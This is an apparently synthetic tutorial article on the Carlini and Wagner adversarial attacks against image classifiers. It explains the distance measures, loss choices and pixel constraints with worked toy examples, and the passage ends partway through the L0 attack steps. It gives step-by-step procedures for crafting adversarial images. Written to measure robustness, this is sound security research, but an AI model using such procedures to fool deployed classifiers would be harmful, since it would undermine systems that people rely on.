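# Carlini and Wagner attacks: measuring how robust a classifier is under three distances

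## What the attacks measure: adversarial examples and three distances

The Carlini and Wagner attacks are three algorithms that search for the smallest change to an image that will make a neural network misclassify it. Each algorithm measures the size of the change differently. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, of the University of California, Berkeley, intended the attacks to measure how well networks resist such changes. Researchers were proposing defenses, but the attacks then in use, which could fool an ordinary network, were often too weak to show whether a defense worked.

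In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, broke defensive distillation, then the best-known defence, by modifying an attack by other researchers. In August they introduced three attacks of their own in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy published in 2017. The networks in both papers are now about ten years old, and the figures for them are of historical interest only.

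### The classifier

An image, to a classifier, is a list x of n pixel values, scaled here to run from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function. At the end comes one score per class. These scores are the logits, Z(x), and they can be of any size and either sign. A last step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities F(x):

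F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

The probabilities add up to 1, and the network's answer, C(x), is the class with the highest probability. This is also the class with the highest logit, because the softmax keeps the logits in order. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, if one logit is 1.6 higher than the other, its class has a probability of about 83%. If it is 10 higher, the probability is more than 99.99%.

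Engineers train such a network by gradient descent. They choose a loss, a number that is high when the network's answers are bad, and compute its gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Then they shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. An attacker can use the same method but hold the weights fixed and change the pixels instead. Carlini and Wagner presented this as their first insight in the slides for their 2017 symposium talk, reasoning that since gradient descent is very good at training networks, it could also be used to break them.

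### Adversarial examples and who makes them

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong class. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first described them for image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Their experiments show that the direction of the change matters much more than its size. On one small network that reads handwritten digits, changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (as a root mean square) made the network misclassify every training image. Random noise about five times as large, 0.3 per pixel, caused errors on only 5% of them. A network's accuracy on noisy images is therefore a poor measure of how well it resists deliberate attacks.

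A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong class, t, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. For example, an attack that must make a network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign is targeted. Targeted attacks are at least as hard as untargeted ones, because every targeted success is also an untargeted success. Carlini and Wagner mostly use targeted attacks.

Attackers also differ in what they know. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) ranked them in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. The strongest attacker has both the training data and the network, the next has only the network and its weights, and one further down can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and Wagner assume a white-box attack throughout, meaning that the attacker knows the model and its parameters. This assumption favours the attacker, but it suits a measurement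 of robustness because the attacker needs the weights to compute gradients, and a defence that works only while the weights stay secret has not made the network itself more robust. Secrecy also protects less than one might hope, since Szegedy and colleagues had already found that many adversarial examples made on one network fool another, even one trained on different images.

### An attack gives an upper bound

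How robust is a classifier at a given image? Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, defined it as the size of the smallest change that alters the class. For a targeted attack the corresponding problem is

minimise D(x, x + δ) such that C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

where δ is the change, D is some distance, and the last condition keeps every pixel within its legal range. A minimum-norm attack tries to solve this problem, whereas other attacks settle for any adversarial example within a fixed distance.

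Szegedy and colleagues said the nearest adversarial example is hard to compute exactly in general, so they approximated it, as nearly everyone has since. An attack therefore gives only an upper bound on robustness. If it finds an adversarial example at distance 2, the true robustness is at most 2, but the search may have missed a nearer example at, say, 1.5. A lower bound requires a proof, for instance that no change smaller than 0.5 can alter the class. Carlini and Wagner list proofs and attacks as the two ways to evaluate robustness, and their own work consists of attacks.

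A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that a classifier is robust. If the search finds only distant adversarial examples, or none, either the classifier is robust or the search is poor, and the distance alone isn't enough to tell which. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) uses a looser definition, in which a network is robust when adversarial examples are difficult to find. People often use the word this way, but it makes robustness depend on who is searching. A better search can change the estimate of the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but not the distance itself.

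### Three distances

All of this leaves D open. Carlini and Wagner use three members of one family, the p-norms, which measure a change v by ‖v‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). In the case of L0 the formula breaks down and a simple count takes its place. Between an original x and a changed image x′:

- **L0** is the number of pixels i for which xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ. It ignores how far each pixel moves.
- **L2** is √(Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²), the ordinary Euclidean length of the change.
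- **L∞** is maxᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|, the largest change to any one value. It ignores how many pixels move.

By 2016, researchers had used all three distances. Szegedy and colleagues used L2, as did Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who also showed how to adapt their method to other norms. Papernot and colleagues used L0, reasoning that an attack disturbs the image less if it changes only a small fraction of the pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made the most explicit argument, for L∞, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They pointed out that digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard everything below 1/255 of the range. A classifier therefore has no good reason to respond to smaller changes, however many pixels they affect.

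The choice of distance also mattered for claims of safety. The inventors of defensive distillation first tested it against an L0 attack. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) then reported that it also stopped an attack built for L∞.

Carlini and Wagner do not claim that any of the three distances perfectly measures what people see. They argue only that two images will look alike if the distance between them is small enough under any one of the three, so a defence must at least hold up under all of them. This argument depends on how small the distance is. L0 counts a pixel that goes from black to white the same as one that shifts by a shade, and Carlini and Wagner concede that their own L0 changes to handwritten digits are visible. Images can also look alike when the distance is large. A detailed photograph shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same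 to a person but may be far from the original under all three distances.

Published figures also differ in their units. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once in L0 if any of its three colour values changes, while Papernot and colleagues' attack counts each colour value separately. Szegedy and colleagues divide the sum of squares by the number of pixels before taking the root, so their 0.058 on a 784-pixel digit corresponds to a plain L2 length of about 1.6. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide the length of the change by the length of the image.

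Image size also affects L2 distance, and the experiments use three standard datasets with images of different sizes. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, 28 pixels square, in ten classes. CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures of animals and vehicles, 32 pixels square, also in ten classes. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Carlini and Wagner attacked an ImageNet network, Inception v3, which takes images of 299 by 299 pixels. Changing every value in an image by 0.01 gives an L∞ distance of 0.01 on all three datasets, but an L2 distance of 0.28 on MNIST and about 5.2 on ImageNet.

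### A four-pixel image

A toy case shows how much depends on the distance. Take an image of four pixels, each at 0.5, and a classifier with two classes whose logits are linear in the pixels. The true class leads the target by

4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2.4

logits, which comes to 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 2.4 = 1.6. This quantity is the logit margin: the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. It is negative when the target wins, so the attacker has to bring it down from 1.6 to just below zero.

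L0 counts how many pixels change, regardless of how far each one moves, so the attacker picks the pixel with the largest weight. Lowering x₁ by 0.4 reduces the weighted sum by 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. No other pixel could achieve this alone. Pixel x₂ would have to fall by 0.8, but it can fall by only 0.5.

Under L2, the shortest change alters each pixel in proportion to its weight. For a linear classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the length of this change as the lead divided by the Euclidean length of the weight vector. Here the shortest change has length 1.6/√(16 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 1.6/√22 ≈ 0.341.

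L∞ counts only the largest change to any pixel, so the attacker gains nothing by leaving a pixel unchanged. The attacker lowers all four pixels by the same amount, which is 1.6 divided by the sum of the weights instead of their Euclidean length: 1.6/(4 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 0.2.

| Nearest under | New image | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | (0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | **1** | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| L2 | (0.209, 0.355, 0.427, 0.427) | 4 | **0.341** | 0.291 |
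| L∞ | (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | 4 | 0.4 | **0.2** |

(At each of these points the two classes tie exactly, and the slightest further push gives the target the win.)

The three answers are different images. One has a single nearly black pixel and another is slightly darker throughout, but both are the same L2 distance from the original.

In this case the upper and lower bounds are equal. If no pixel changes by more than 0.2, the lead cannot fall by more than 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, so no adversarial example is closer than 0.2 in L∞. The proof is this short because the classifier is linear. In a deep network, the effect of each pixel depends on all the others, so no such short proof is available.

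The toy example also shows why large images are so vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that if a linear model has n inputs with weights of average size m, moving each input by ε can shift the output by εmn. Here the shift is 0.2 × 2 × 4 = 1.6. If the image had 784 pixels, as in MNIST, with the same lead and average weight, the change needed per pixel would drop to about 0.001, roughly a quarter of the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

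### The attacks that existed by 2016

Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser, to minimise the size of the change plus a loss term while keeping pixels within their limits, and searched for the best weighting of the two terms. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced this with a single step, the fast gradient sign method: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss), which moves every pixel by the same ε in whichever direction raises the loss on the correct class. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) took many small steps of this kind, and in one variant aimed them at the class with the lowest predicted probability. JSMA, the saliency-map attack of Papernot and colleagues, uses gradients to rank pixels by how useful they are for reaching a target class, and changes the highest-ranked ones until the network outputs that class. On MNIST it reached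 the target class 97% of the time and changed about 4% of the pixels on average. DeepFool, an untargeted attack, treats the network as if it were linear, uses the formula above to move to the nearest class boundary, and repeats from the new point until the class changes.

On the four-pixel image, DeepFool's first step gives the L2 answer, and the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.2 gives the L∞ answer. Real networks are not linear, and on them these shortcuts can miss the smallest change. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran three attacks on one MNIST network and reported the average length of the change as a fraction of the length of the image. The fast gradient sign method gave 1.0, L-BFGS gave 0.25 and DeepFool gave 0.20. Judged by the fast gradient sign method alone, the network would have seemed five times as robust as it did under DeepFool. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since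 it uses L2 to judge an attack designed for L∞, and with one ε for the whole dataset. Neither problem applies to L-BFGS, yet it also overestimated the distance. Even 0.20 may be too high, because DeepFool is greedy and, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge, may not find the smallest change.

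## Choosing the objective: the loss, its weight and the pixel limits

The attacker looks for the smallest change δ such that C(x + δ) = t and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Gradient descent can't solve this directly because C(x + δ) is a label, which stays the same as the pixel values change until it suddenly switches. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and doesn't indicate how to change the pixels.

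Carlini and Wagner deal with this in two steps. They replace the label with a function f that changes gradually with the pixels and satisfies f(x′) ≤ 0 exactly when C(x′) = t. Then they drop the condition on the class and charge for violating it instead:

minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ) such that x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The constant c > 0 sets the weight of f, so that one unit of f counts as much as c units of distance. Optimisation textbooks call this a penalty method. Szegedy and colleagues had already attacked networks in this way, but they weighted the distance instead, so a large weight in their formula corresponds to a small c here. For f they used a training loss, typically the cross-entropy, which for a target t is −log F(x′)ₜ. A later review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), treats the choice of f as the only difference between the two formulations.

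Carlini and Wagner tried seven candidates for f and settled on the sixth:

f₆(x′) = (max_{i≠t} Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ)⁺

Here (e)⁺ stands for e if e is positive and for 0 otherwise. So f₆ equals the logit margin while the target is losing, and zero once the target wins. (The finished attack can also require a lead of κ logits, by lowering the floor from 0 to −κ.)

### What the constant c does

The four-pixel image shows the effect of c exactly. All its pixels are at 0.5, the weights are 4, 2, 1 and 1, and the logit margin starts at 1.6. With the squared L2 distance, which the L2 attack uses, the objective is

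δ₁² + δ₂² + δ₃² + δ₄² + c · (1.6 + 4δ₁ + 2δ₂ + δ₃ + δ₄)⁺

While the margin is positive, the derivative of the objective with respect to δ₁ is 2δ₁ + 4c, which is zero at δ₁ = −2c. Similarly, δ₂ = −c and δ₃ = δ₄ = −c/2. Together these changes lower the margin by 8c + 2c + c/2 + c/2 = 11c. The target therefore ties only if 11c is at least 1.6, which means c must be at least 1.6/11 ≈ 0.145.

When c is below 0.145, the attack fails even with perfect optimisation. For example, at c = 0.1 the best image is (0.3, 0.4, 0.45, 0.45), and the true class still leads by 0.5 logits. At c = 0.145 the optimum is the nearest L2 adversarial example, at a distance of 0.341. Raising c further doesn't move the optimum. A larger change to the image would increase the distance term without reducing f₆, which is already zero, and a smaller change would increase c · f₆ by more than it reduced the distance term.

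The threshold of 0.145 is the rate at which the smallest possible squared distance grows with each extra logit of lead, so it depends on both the image and the network. Halving the lead would halve the threshold. Multiplying all the network's logits by 100 would divide the threshold by 100 without changing the network's classifications. With the plain L2 distance instead of its square, the threshold is 1/√22 ≈ 0.213, and below it the best image is the unchanged original.

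A very large c would therefore be fine if gradient descent always found the exact optimum. Suppose plain gradient descent starts from the original image with c = 10 and a step size of 0.01. The first step lowers x₁ by 0.01 × 10 × 4 = 0.4, x₂ by 0.2 and the other two by 0.1 each. The weighted sum falls by 2.2, when 1.6 would have been enough, and the distance is 0.469. Now f₆ is zero, so only the distance term has a gradient, and each further step shrinks the change by 2%. After 15 of these steps the distance is 0.346, less than 2% above the optimum.

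The toy attack recovers because the classifier is linear. The gradient of the margin points the same way everywhere, so the first step was too long but in the right direction. In a deep network, the gradient varies across the input space. The direction that lowers f fastest at the original image may lead to a distant part of the class boundary, and the distance term then only pulls the image straight back towards the original. The search can therefore settle at a boundary point much farther away than the nearest one. Carlini and Wagner describe this as gradient descent becoming overly greedy, because with a large c the early steps reduce f without taking distance into account.

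Carlini and Wagner ran the attack with f₆ on MNIST for values of the weight c between 0.01 and 100. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1 and always succeeded when it was above 1, but the larger values produced adversarial examples that were further away. They concluded that the best choice is usually the smallest c that succeeds, which they find for each image by a modified binary search. The result was within 5% of the best that the same gradient descent reached with any c for 70% of instances, and within 30% for 98%. These percentages don't measure how close the attack came to the true nearest adversarial example.

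The search over c also accounts for much of the attack's computation. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) plotted the best c that the attack found for different MNIST images. The values ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of more than 65,000, and networks trained on adversarial examples often needed higher values. A single c for a whole dataset would therefore fail on some images and change others more than necessary.

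Their own attack does not use c. It keeps the changed image on a sphere around the original, and after each step it slightly shrinks the sphere if the image is adversarial or enlarges it if not. In untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, this method performed better than Carlini and Wagner's and took less than 10 minutes, compared with over 35 hours for theirs.

The penalty's weight can also change during the search. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, raise the weight while the image is not adversarial and lower it afterwards. Updating at every step made the weight spike, so they averaged it over recent steps. On one MNIST image, averaging reduced the final L2 distance from 2.13 to 1.71.

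### The seven candidates

All seven functions use either the probabilities F or the logits Z. Two, f₃ and f₇, apply the softplus function, softplus(e) = log(1 + exp(e)), and two, f₁ and f₅, take the logarithm of a probability. The table gives the formulas as Carlini and Wagner printed them, and it assumes that an input is classified as the target when the target class ties for the highest score.

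| | Formula as printed | Is f ≤ 0 exactly when the target wins? |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | −loss_{F,t}(x′) + 1 | No: the sign doesn't fit the class |
| f₂ | (max_{i≠t} F(x′)ᵢ − F(x′)ₜ)⁺ | Yes |
| f₃ | softplus(max_{i≠t} F(x′)ᵢ − F(x′)ₜ) − log 2 | Yes |
| f₄ | (0.5 − F(x′)ₜ)⁺ | No: it requires more than a win |
| f₅ | −log(2F(x′)ₜ − 2) | Undefined |
| f₆ | (max_{i≠t} Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ)⁺ | Yes |
| f₇ | softplus(max_{i≠t} Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ) − log 2 | Yes |

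The softplus is a smooth version of (e)⁺. It equals log 2 at a tie, which is why f₃ and f₇ subtract that amount.

Besides the problem with its constants, f₁ as printed would drive the image away from the target when minimised. The cross-entropy for the target falls as the target gains probability, so its negative rises. The minus sign would make sense if the loss were for the correct class s, which is how the line explaining the symbols defines it. But that version only pushes the probability of s below 1/e ≈ 0.37 and favours no particular target.

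With f₄, the penalty disappears only when the target has a probability of at least 0.5, although with ten classes the target can win with barely more than 0.1. The formula for f₅ takes the logarithm of 2F(x′)ₜ − 2, which is undefined because this quantity is never positive. The natural correction is −log(2F(x′)ₜ), which equals the cross-entropy for the target minus a constant. It reaches zero at a probability of 0.5, so its threshold, like that of f₄, can be higher than necessary.

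f₆ and f₇ differ beyond the boundary, where the target class has the highest score. There, f₆ stays at zero, but f₇ keeps falling towards −log 2 as the target's lead grows. On the four-pixel image, the exact optimum under f₇ lies on the boundary only at c ≈ 0.291. At c = 1, it is at a distance of about 0.58, whereas the optimum under f₆ remains at 0.341. Searching for the smallest successful c removes most of this extra distance.

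### How the candidates compared

Carlini and Wagner combined each function with three ways of keeping pixels within their limits and tested all 21 combinations on 1,000 random instances. For each instance they took 20 search steps over c, with 10,000 iterations of Adam at every step. Adam is a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size separately for each variable. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum gave equally good solutions but took longer. The functions ranked the same on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so they printed only the MNIST figures. These are the results when the target is a random wrong class, with the mean L2 distortion followed by the success rate:

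| | Change of variables | Clipping inside the objective | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| f₂ | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| f₃ | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| f₄ | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| f₅ | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
| f₆ | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| f₇ | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

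The mean distances for f₂ and f₆ can't be compared directly, because they cover successful attacks only. In the first column f₂ has the lower mean, 3.22 against 3.47, but it failed on more than half of the instances, presumably the harder ones. Against the easiest target for each image, f₂ had a mean of 4.55 and succeeded 80% of the time. Against the hardest, its mean fell to 2.93 and its success rate to 18%. Harder targets can't really be closer, so the mean fell because only the easy cases were left in it. Over the same change of target, the mean for f₆ rose from 1.94 to 6.03, and f₆ never failed.

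The distances in the table are probably squared. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, ran the L2 attack on an MNIST network of the same design and measured a mean distance of 1.972 for random targets and 1.377 for the easiest targets. Squaring these gives 3.89 and 1.90, close to the 3.47 and 1.94 that Carlini and Wagner report for f₆. If the table's distances are squared, f₁ produced changes about 12% longer than f₆ did, rather than the 25% implied by the raw figures.

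Carlini and Wagner call the cross-entropy, f₁, the worst performer. Their figures don't support this, since f₁ always succeeded while f₂, f₃ and f₄ often failed. It also isn't clear that f₁ was the cross-entropy for the target. If f₅ was −log(2F(x′)ₜ), the obvious repair, it equalled that cross-entropy up to a constant and should have matched f₁. Instead it nearly matched f₇. The repaired f₅ would do so, because it is identical to f₇ with two classes and close to it with ten whenever one rival class dominates. Most likely, the ordinary cross-entropy appears in the table as f₅, only slightly behind the logit margin, and f₁ was something else.

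### Why the logits work better than the probabilities

Carlini and Wagner explain the ranking by how the target class's logit and probability change between an image and its adversarial example. For the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, they moved in a straight line from one to the other and found that the target's logit changed almost linearly (correlation above 0.9). The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at the start and steep near the boundary.

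The target's probability is nearly flat when the true class is far ahead. With two classes, if the true class leads by m logits, the target's probability is F = 1/(1 + eᵐ), and its derivative with respect to the target's logit is F(1 − F). This derivative is 1/4 at a tie but less than one millionth, or roughly 2⁻²⁰, at a lead of 14 logits. Carlini and Wagner report gradients of similar size, about 2⁻²⁰ on average near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, which is about 500,000 times larger.

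No single c suits both ends of such a path. With the plain distance, gradient descent doesn't leave the original image unless c exceeds the inverse of the gradient's size, which here is about a million. With the squared distance, it starts moving but stops when the change has length c/2 times the gradient's size, which is negligible for any ordinary c. A c large enough to get the search going is hundreds of thousands of times too large near the boundary, so the search overshoots. When Carlini and Wagner allowed c to range from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, its average for f₄ was 10⁶. The gradient of the logit margin stays roughly the same size throughout the search, so one moderate c can balance the margin against the distance the whole way.

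This explanation fits f₄ well, and f₂ and f₃ should have the same problem because they also use differences in probability. It fits f₁ only if f₁ was the loss on the correct class. For the loss on the target class, −log F(x′)ₜ, the size of the gradient is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability, which is not tiny even when both of them are. At a lead of 14 logits it is close to 1 per logit, about the same as for the margin.

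A fixed c can't easily balance the cross-entropy of the correct class against distance, as Rony and colleagues explained in 2018. A network often gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, so the cross-entropy starts near zero and grows by several orders of magnitude during the attack. It also has no upper limit, so it can far outweigh the distance term. Their attack still uses cross-entropy, but it rescales the gradient to the same length at every step and has no distance term. Cross-entropy is therefore a workable loss for an attack, provided that a fixed c doesn't have to balance it against distance.

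### Keeping the pixels within their limits

Every pixel must also stay between 0 and 1. Szegedy and colleagues used an optimiser that enforces such limits itself, but Adam does not, so Carlini and Wagner compared three ways to enforce them.

Projection takes an ordinary step and then resets any pixel below 0 to 0 and any pixel above 1 to 1. This can disturb optimisers that use information from earlier steps, such as Adam and momentum methods, because they compute the next step as though the last one had been taken in full, even if projection shortened it.

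Clipping inside the objective lets the pixel variables take any value and replaces f(x + δ) with f(min(max(x + δ, 0), 1)). This keeps the optimiser's internal state consistent, but the search can get stuck. If a variable has drifted to 1.3, the network receives 1. Lowering the variable to 1.2 doesn't change that input, so the derivative of f with respect to the variable is zero, and gradient descent has no slope to follow towards a better value such as 0.8.

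The change of variables avoids illegal values altogether. It introduces a new variable wᵢ for each pixel and sets

x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1), so that δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1) − xᵢ

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so x′ᵢ always lies between 0 and 1, whatever the value of wᵢ. A pixel at 0.5 corresponds to w = 0. To darken the first pixel of the four-pixel image to 0.209, the optimiser moves w₁ to about −0.67. Even w₁ = −5 gives a legal pixel, at about 0.00005. The L2 attack combines this substitution with the logit margin and searches for the w that minimises

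‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c · f(½(tanh(w) + 1))

The tanh change of variables works less well near the ends of the pixel range, where the derivative of x′ᵢ with respect to wᵢ becomes small. This derivative is 2x′ᵢ(1 − x′ᵢ), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel but only about 0.02 for a pixel at 0.01. A completely black pixel would need an infinite w, and MNIST digits have black backgrounds. Carlini and Wagner adjust the scaling factor very slightly to avoid a division by zero, and Adam partly compensates for the small derivatives by using a separate step size for each variable.

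For the good losses, the method of enforcing the pixel limits made little difference. With f₆, all three methods always succeeded, and the mean distortion was 3.41 for projection, 3.47 for the change of variables and 4.11 for clipping. Projection did slightly better than the others, so the expected trouble with using it alongside Adam didn't appear. The method mattered much more with f₂, where projection raised the success rate from 44% to 74% but also raised the mean distortion from 3.22 to 15.06.

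Chen and colleagues reached a similar result for the L2 distance. For random targets, the mean distance was 1.972 with the change of variables and 1.953 with their own projection method. The results differed more when they added a penalty on the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. Raising the weight of this penalty from 0 to 0.01 cut the mean L1 distance from 22.63 to 13.56 with their method, but only from 22.46 to 22.27 with the change of variables.

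They attribute the failure to the L1 penalty's kink at zero change, where ordinary gradient steps are inefficient. Their method handles the kink by restoring any pixel whose change is below a threshold to its original value. The method also uses a different optimiser, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of tanh. Both later attacks by Rony and his co-authors omit the tanh substitution and clip the pixels after each step.

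### Where the logit margin fails

The logit margin depends on the scale of the logits. If all of a network's logits become 100 times larger, its predictions stay the same but f₆ also becomes 100 times larger. An attack that searches for c can compensate with a c 100 times smaller, as long as its search reaches that far. Scaling is a bigger problem for losses based on probabilities, because their gradients can vanish, as they do under defensive distillation. In their 2020 attack, Rony and colleagues remove the margin's dependence on scale by dividing it by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Logits of 5, 3.4 and 1 give 1.6/4 = 0.4, and multiplying all three by 100 still gives 0.4.

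Gradient descent on the margin also needs logits that vary fairly smoothly with the pixels. In *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks*, Grindstaff, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) studied networks with a "tropical" last layer. For each class, this layer adds a set of weights to its inputs and outputs the largest sum minus the smallest. At each step, the gradient of the margin passes through only four of these sums. A step that lowers a class's largest sum may raise another that was just below it, and the next step may reverse this, so the search can swing back and forth with little progress.

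Grindstaff and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on two MNIST networks, each with an ordinary and a tropical last layer. All four versions classified more than 99% of the test images correctly. The standard attack succeeded on 97% of images for each network with the ordinary layer, but on only 61% and 42% with the tropical one. They then replaced each maximum and minimum in the objective with a sum over all values beyond a threshold, so that the gradient depended on several large values at once. Success against the tropical layers rose to 72% and 63%. It reached 98% and 87% when they also started the search from ten random points near each image and kept the best result, so most of the apparent robustness had come from the difficulty of the search.

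## Running the three attacks step by step

The L2 attack can apply gradient descent directly to the objective with the logit margin and the tanh substitution. The L0 and L∞ distances are less suited to gradient descent, so their attacks repeat a similar search many times. Before each new search, the L0 attack reduces the set of pixels it may change, while the L∞ attack lowers the limit on how much any pixel may change.

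Carlini (2016) released TensorFlow code for all three attacks in *nn robust attacks*. The code differs from the paper in places, and two of the paper's formulas are wrong as printed.

### The L2 attack

The attack needs an image x, a target class t and access to the network's logits and gradients.

1. Convert each pixel to its new variable, wᵢ = arctanh(2xᵢ − 1), so that the search starts from the unchanged image. Shrink 2xᵢ − 1 very slightly first, to keep w finite for fully black and white pixels.
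2. Set c to a small value such as 0.001. Starting low makes it possible to find the smallest c that works.
3. Run Adam on w for a fixed number of steps to minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), where x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1).
4. After every step, check whether the network assigns x′ to the target class. If it does, and x′ is closer to x than any earlier success, save it. The last image of a run may not even be adversarial, because the distance term keeps pulling it back across the class boundary.
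5. Choose a new c and return to step 3, with w back at its starting value and a fresh optimiser. As long as nothing has succeeded, multiply c by 10. After the first success, try the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that succeeded.
6. Repeat the search from several random points near the image, because gradient descent from a single point can get stuck in a local minimum. Draw these points uniformly from a ball around x whose radius is the distance of the closest adversarial example so far.
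7. Round every pixel value to the nearest of the 256 levels that an 8-bit image can store, and check the class again. If rounding has undone the attack, repair it by greedy search, changing one pixel value at a time.

Carlini's (2016) *l2_attack.py* implements the first five steps. By default, it tries nine values of c with 10,000 Adam steps each, or 90,000 gradient steps per image. The file omits the paper's random restarts and rounding, so users have to add them.

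On the four-pixel image, where the smallest c that works is 0.145, the nine values would be 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 0.55, 0.325, 0.2125, 0.156 and 0.128. With perfect optimisation, the first three fail, the next five succeed and the last fails. The search therefore ends with a working c of 0.156, about 7% above the threshold. If every value failed, the ninth would be 100,000. If the user asks for ten or more values, the program, as a safeguard, uses the smallest c that has already succeeded as the last value, or 10¹⁰ if none has.

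Bisection assumes that if one value of c works, every larger value works too. This is true of the exact optimum, but gradient descent can fail at a large c after succeeding at a smaller one. The attack saves the closest successful example from the whole search, so such a failure can't erase an example already found, but it can send the search for c in the wrong direction.

#### Why the search needs so many steps

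Black pixels are one reason the attack needs many steps. In Carlini's L2 code, a black pixel starts at w ≈ −7.60. Adam's step size depends little on the size of the gradient, and a typical step moves each variable by about the learning rate, here 0.01. Brightening a black pixel to 0.01 requires raising w to about −2.30, which takes roughly 530 steps. Reaching 0.1 takes about 120 more. Most of an MNIST image is black, so an attack that stops after 100 steps can hardly change the background.

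Running Adam for far more than 1,000 steps is seldom necessary. Carlini and Wagner report that it came within 95% of the optimum in 1,000 steps 92% of the time, though they ran 10,000 steps "for completeness".

#### Where the restarts begin

Nearly every random starting point is about as far from the original image as the best adversarial example so far, but in a random direction. This is because the points are drawn from a ball with that distance as its radius, and in 784 dimensions, one for each pixel of an MNIST digit, half of a ball's volume lies in the outermost 0.1% of its radius. Few of these points will be adversarial themselves, since random noise of this size rarely changes the class, but gradient descent from them can approach the class boundary from another side and perhaps find a nearer part of it. Some coordinates of a random point will fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and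 an implementation has to clip these before converting them to w.

#### How rounding can undo an attack

Neighbouring levels of an 8-bit image are 1/255 apart, so rounding removes any change smaller than 1/510, or about 0.00196. An input to Inception v3 has 268,203 colour values. A change of L2 length 1 spread evenly over them moves each value by 0.00193, and rounding restores the original photograph exactly. A real attack spreads its change unevenly, so some of it remains after rounding. On an MNIST digit, a change of the same length spread evenly moves each pixel by 0.036, or about nine levels, so rounding matters much less.

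Earlier researchers had mostly ignored the problem. Carlini and Wagner point out that it rarely affects the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.1, which changes each pixel by about 25 levels. Their own attacks make smaller changes, so they could not ignore it.

Suppose the four-pixel image can store only the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The nearest L2 adversarial example, (0.209, 0.355, 0.427, 0.427), rounds to (0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5), which puts the true class back in the lead by 0.1 logits. The repair lowers the third pixel by one level, which gives the target a lead of 0.15 at a distance of 0.433 from the original image. Lowering the first pixel instead would give the target a lead of 0.9, but at a distance of 0.559.

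Carlini and Wagner say that the greedy search changes one pixel value at a time, but not how to choose the pixel. The example suggests choosing the change that restores the target class while adding the least distance. When no single change is enough, the gradient of the margin shows which pixel helps most. Their greedy search never failed, and they report success rates measured after rounding.

### The L0 attack

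Gradient descent can't directly minimize the number of changed pixels, because that number stays the same when a changed pixel's value moves a little further and jumps by one when an unchanged pixel's value moves at all. Carlini and Wagner therefore find which pixels to change by elimination, using the L2 attack to decide which ones to drop.

1. Allow the attack to change every pixel.
2. Set c very low, for example to 10⁻⁴, and run the L2 attack on the allowed pixels only. If it fails, double c and try again. Give up once c passes a high limit, such as 10¹⁰.
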